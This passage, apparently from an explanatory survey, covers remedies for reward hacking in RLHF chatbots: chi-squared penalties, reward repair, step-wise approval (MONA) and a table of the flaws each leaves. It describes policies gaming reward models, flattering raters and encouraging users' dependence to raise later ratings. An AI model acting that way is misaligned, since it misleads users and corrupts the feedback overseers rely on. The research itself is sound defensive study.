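In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without any penalty reduced this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94, a small difference given that the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. The researchers did not train a policy directly on the larger reward model because they found that it could be hacked too.

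The guarantee concerns averages and requires a positive correlation between ratings and sound advice. That correlation is positive over all café owners but negative among the exploitable ones, so a policy could meet the guarantee and still give exploitable owners worse advice. The χ² penalty is also weaker against behaviour that was already common in the base policy. Making every answer flattering gives a χ² of only 9 if the base policy flattered 10% of the time, compared with 199 if it flattered 0.5% of the time.

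*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition of hacking to analyse a different approach, which corrects the proxy reward itself. It includes a proof that the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well as the reference policy. Since the corrections come from feedback, raters who like flattery could still undermine them.

In longer tasks, small changes to each action can add up to a very different result. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalised changes in how often the policy reached each situation. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a χ² penalty on actions alone gave a score of −74.8, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. Applying the penalty to situations as well raised the score to −47.6. The two penalties are identical for single answers, but the broader one may become useful for chatbots trained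 on whole conversations.

### Approving one step at a time

Training on whole conversations can also reward a chatbot for influencing the user early in ways that raise its later ratings. Suppose the café owner would give a 5 to a first reply that encourages her to depend on the chatbot, then a 9 to the second reply. If the first reply were frank, she would give it a 7 and the second reply a 6. Training on the total rating would favour the reply that encourages dependence, by 14 points to 13.

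Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which trains each step without credit for later rewards. In the example, the frank reply would then win by 7 to 5. Whoever approves a step can still consider where it is likely to lead, so a policy can learn to plan ahead as long as the approver understands the value of each step.

The method removes the incentive to set up a later exploit, but not the incentive to flatter the approver now. It may also prevent the policy from learning a good strategy whose early steps look pointless. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on software development, loan applications and a simple grid-based game, so its effect on chatbots that learn from users' ratings is still unclear.

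### The flaws that remain

Several remedies work well against a flaw in one reward model and badly against a preference that most raters share:

| Remedy | Flaw it addresses | Flaw it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight rating (Liang and colleagues) | Ratings given before the consequences appear | Outcomes the simulator can't predict, and flattery without consequences |
| Fuller records and checking tools | Actions the rater can't see | Convincing mistakes the rater can't recognise |
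| Median of raters (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Strategic or extreme raters | Biases that most raters share, and neglect of a minority's strong needs |
| Ensembles (Coste and colleagues; Eisenstein and colleagues) | Errors peculiar to one reward model | Errors common to all of them |
| Adversarial training (Bukharin and colleagues) | Strange answers that one reward model overrates | Flattery that every reward model overrates |
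| Agreement penalty (Shapira and colleagues) | Growing agreement with false beliefs | The base policy's own sycophancy, and agreement the detector misses |
| Linear-probe penalty (Papadatos and Freedman) | Sycophancy the probe can detect in the reward model | Forms unlike the probe's training examples |
| Early stopping | Decline late in training | Exploits learned early |
| χ² penalty (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Rare answers with extreme scores | Overrated answers that were already common |
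| Approval of single steps (Farquhar and colleagues) | Exploits spread over several steps | A single answer that misleads the approver |
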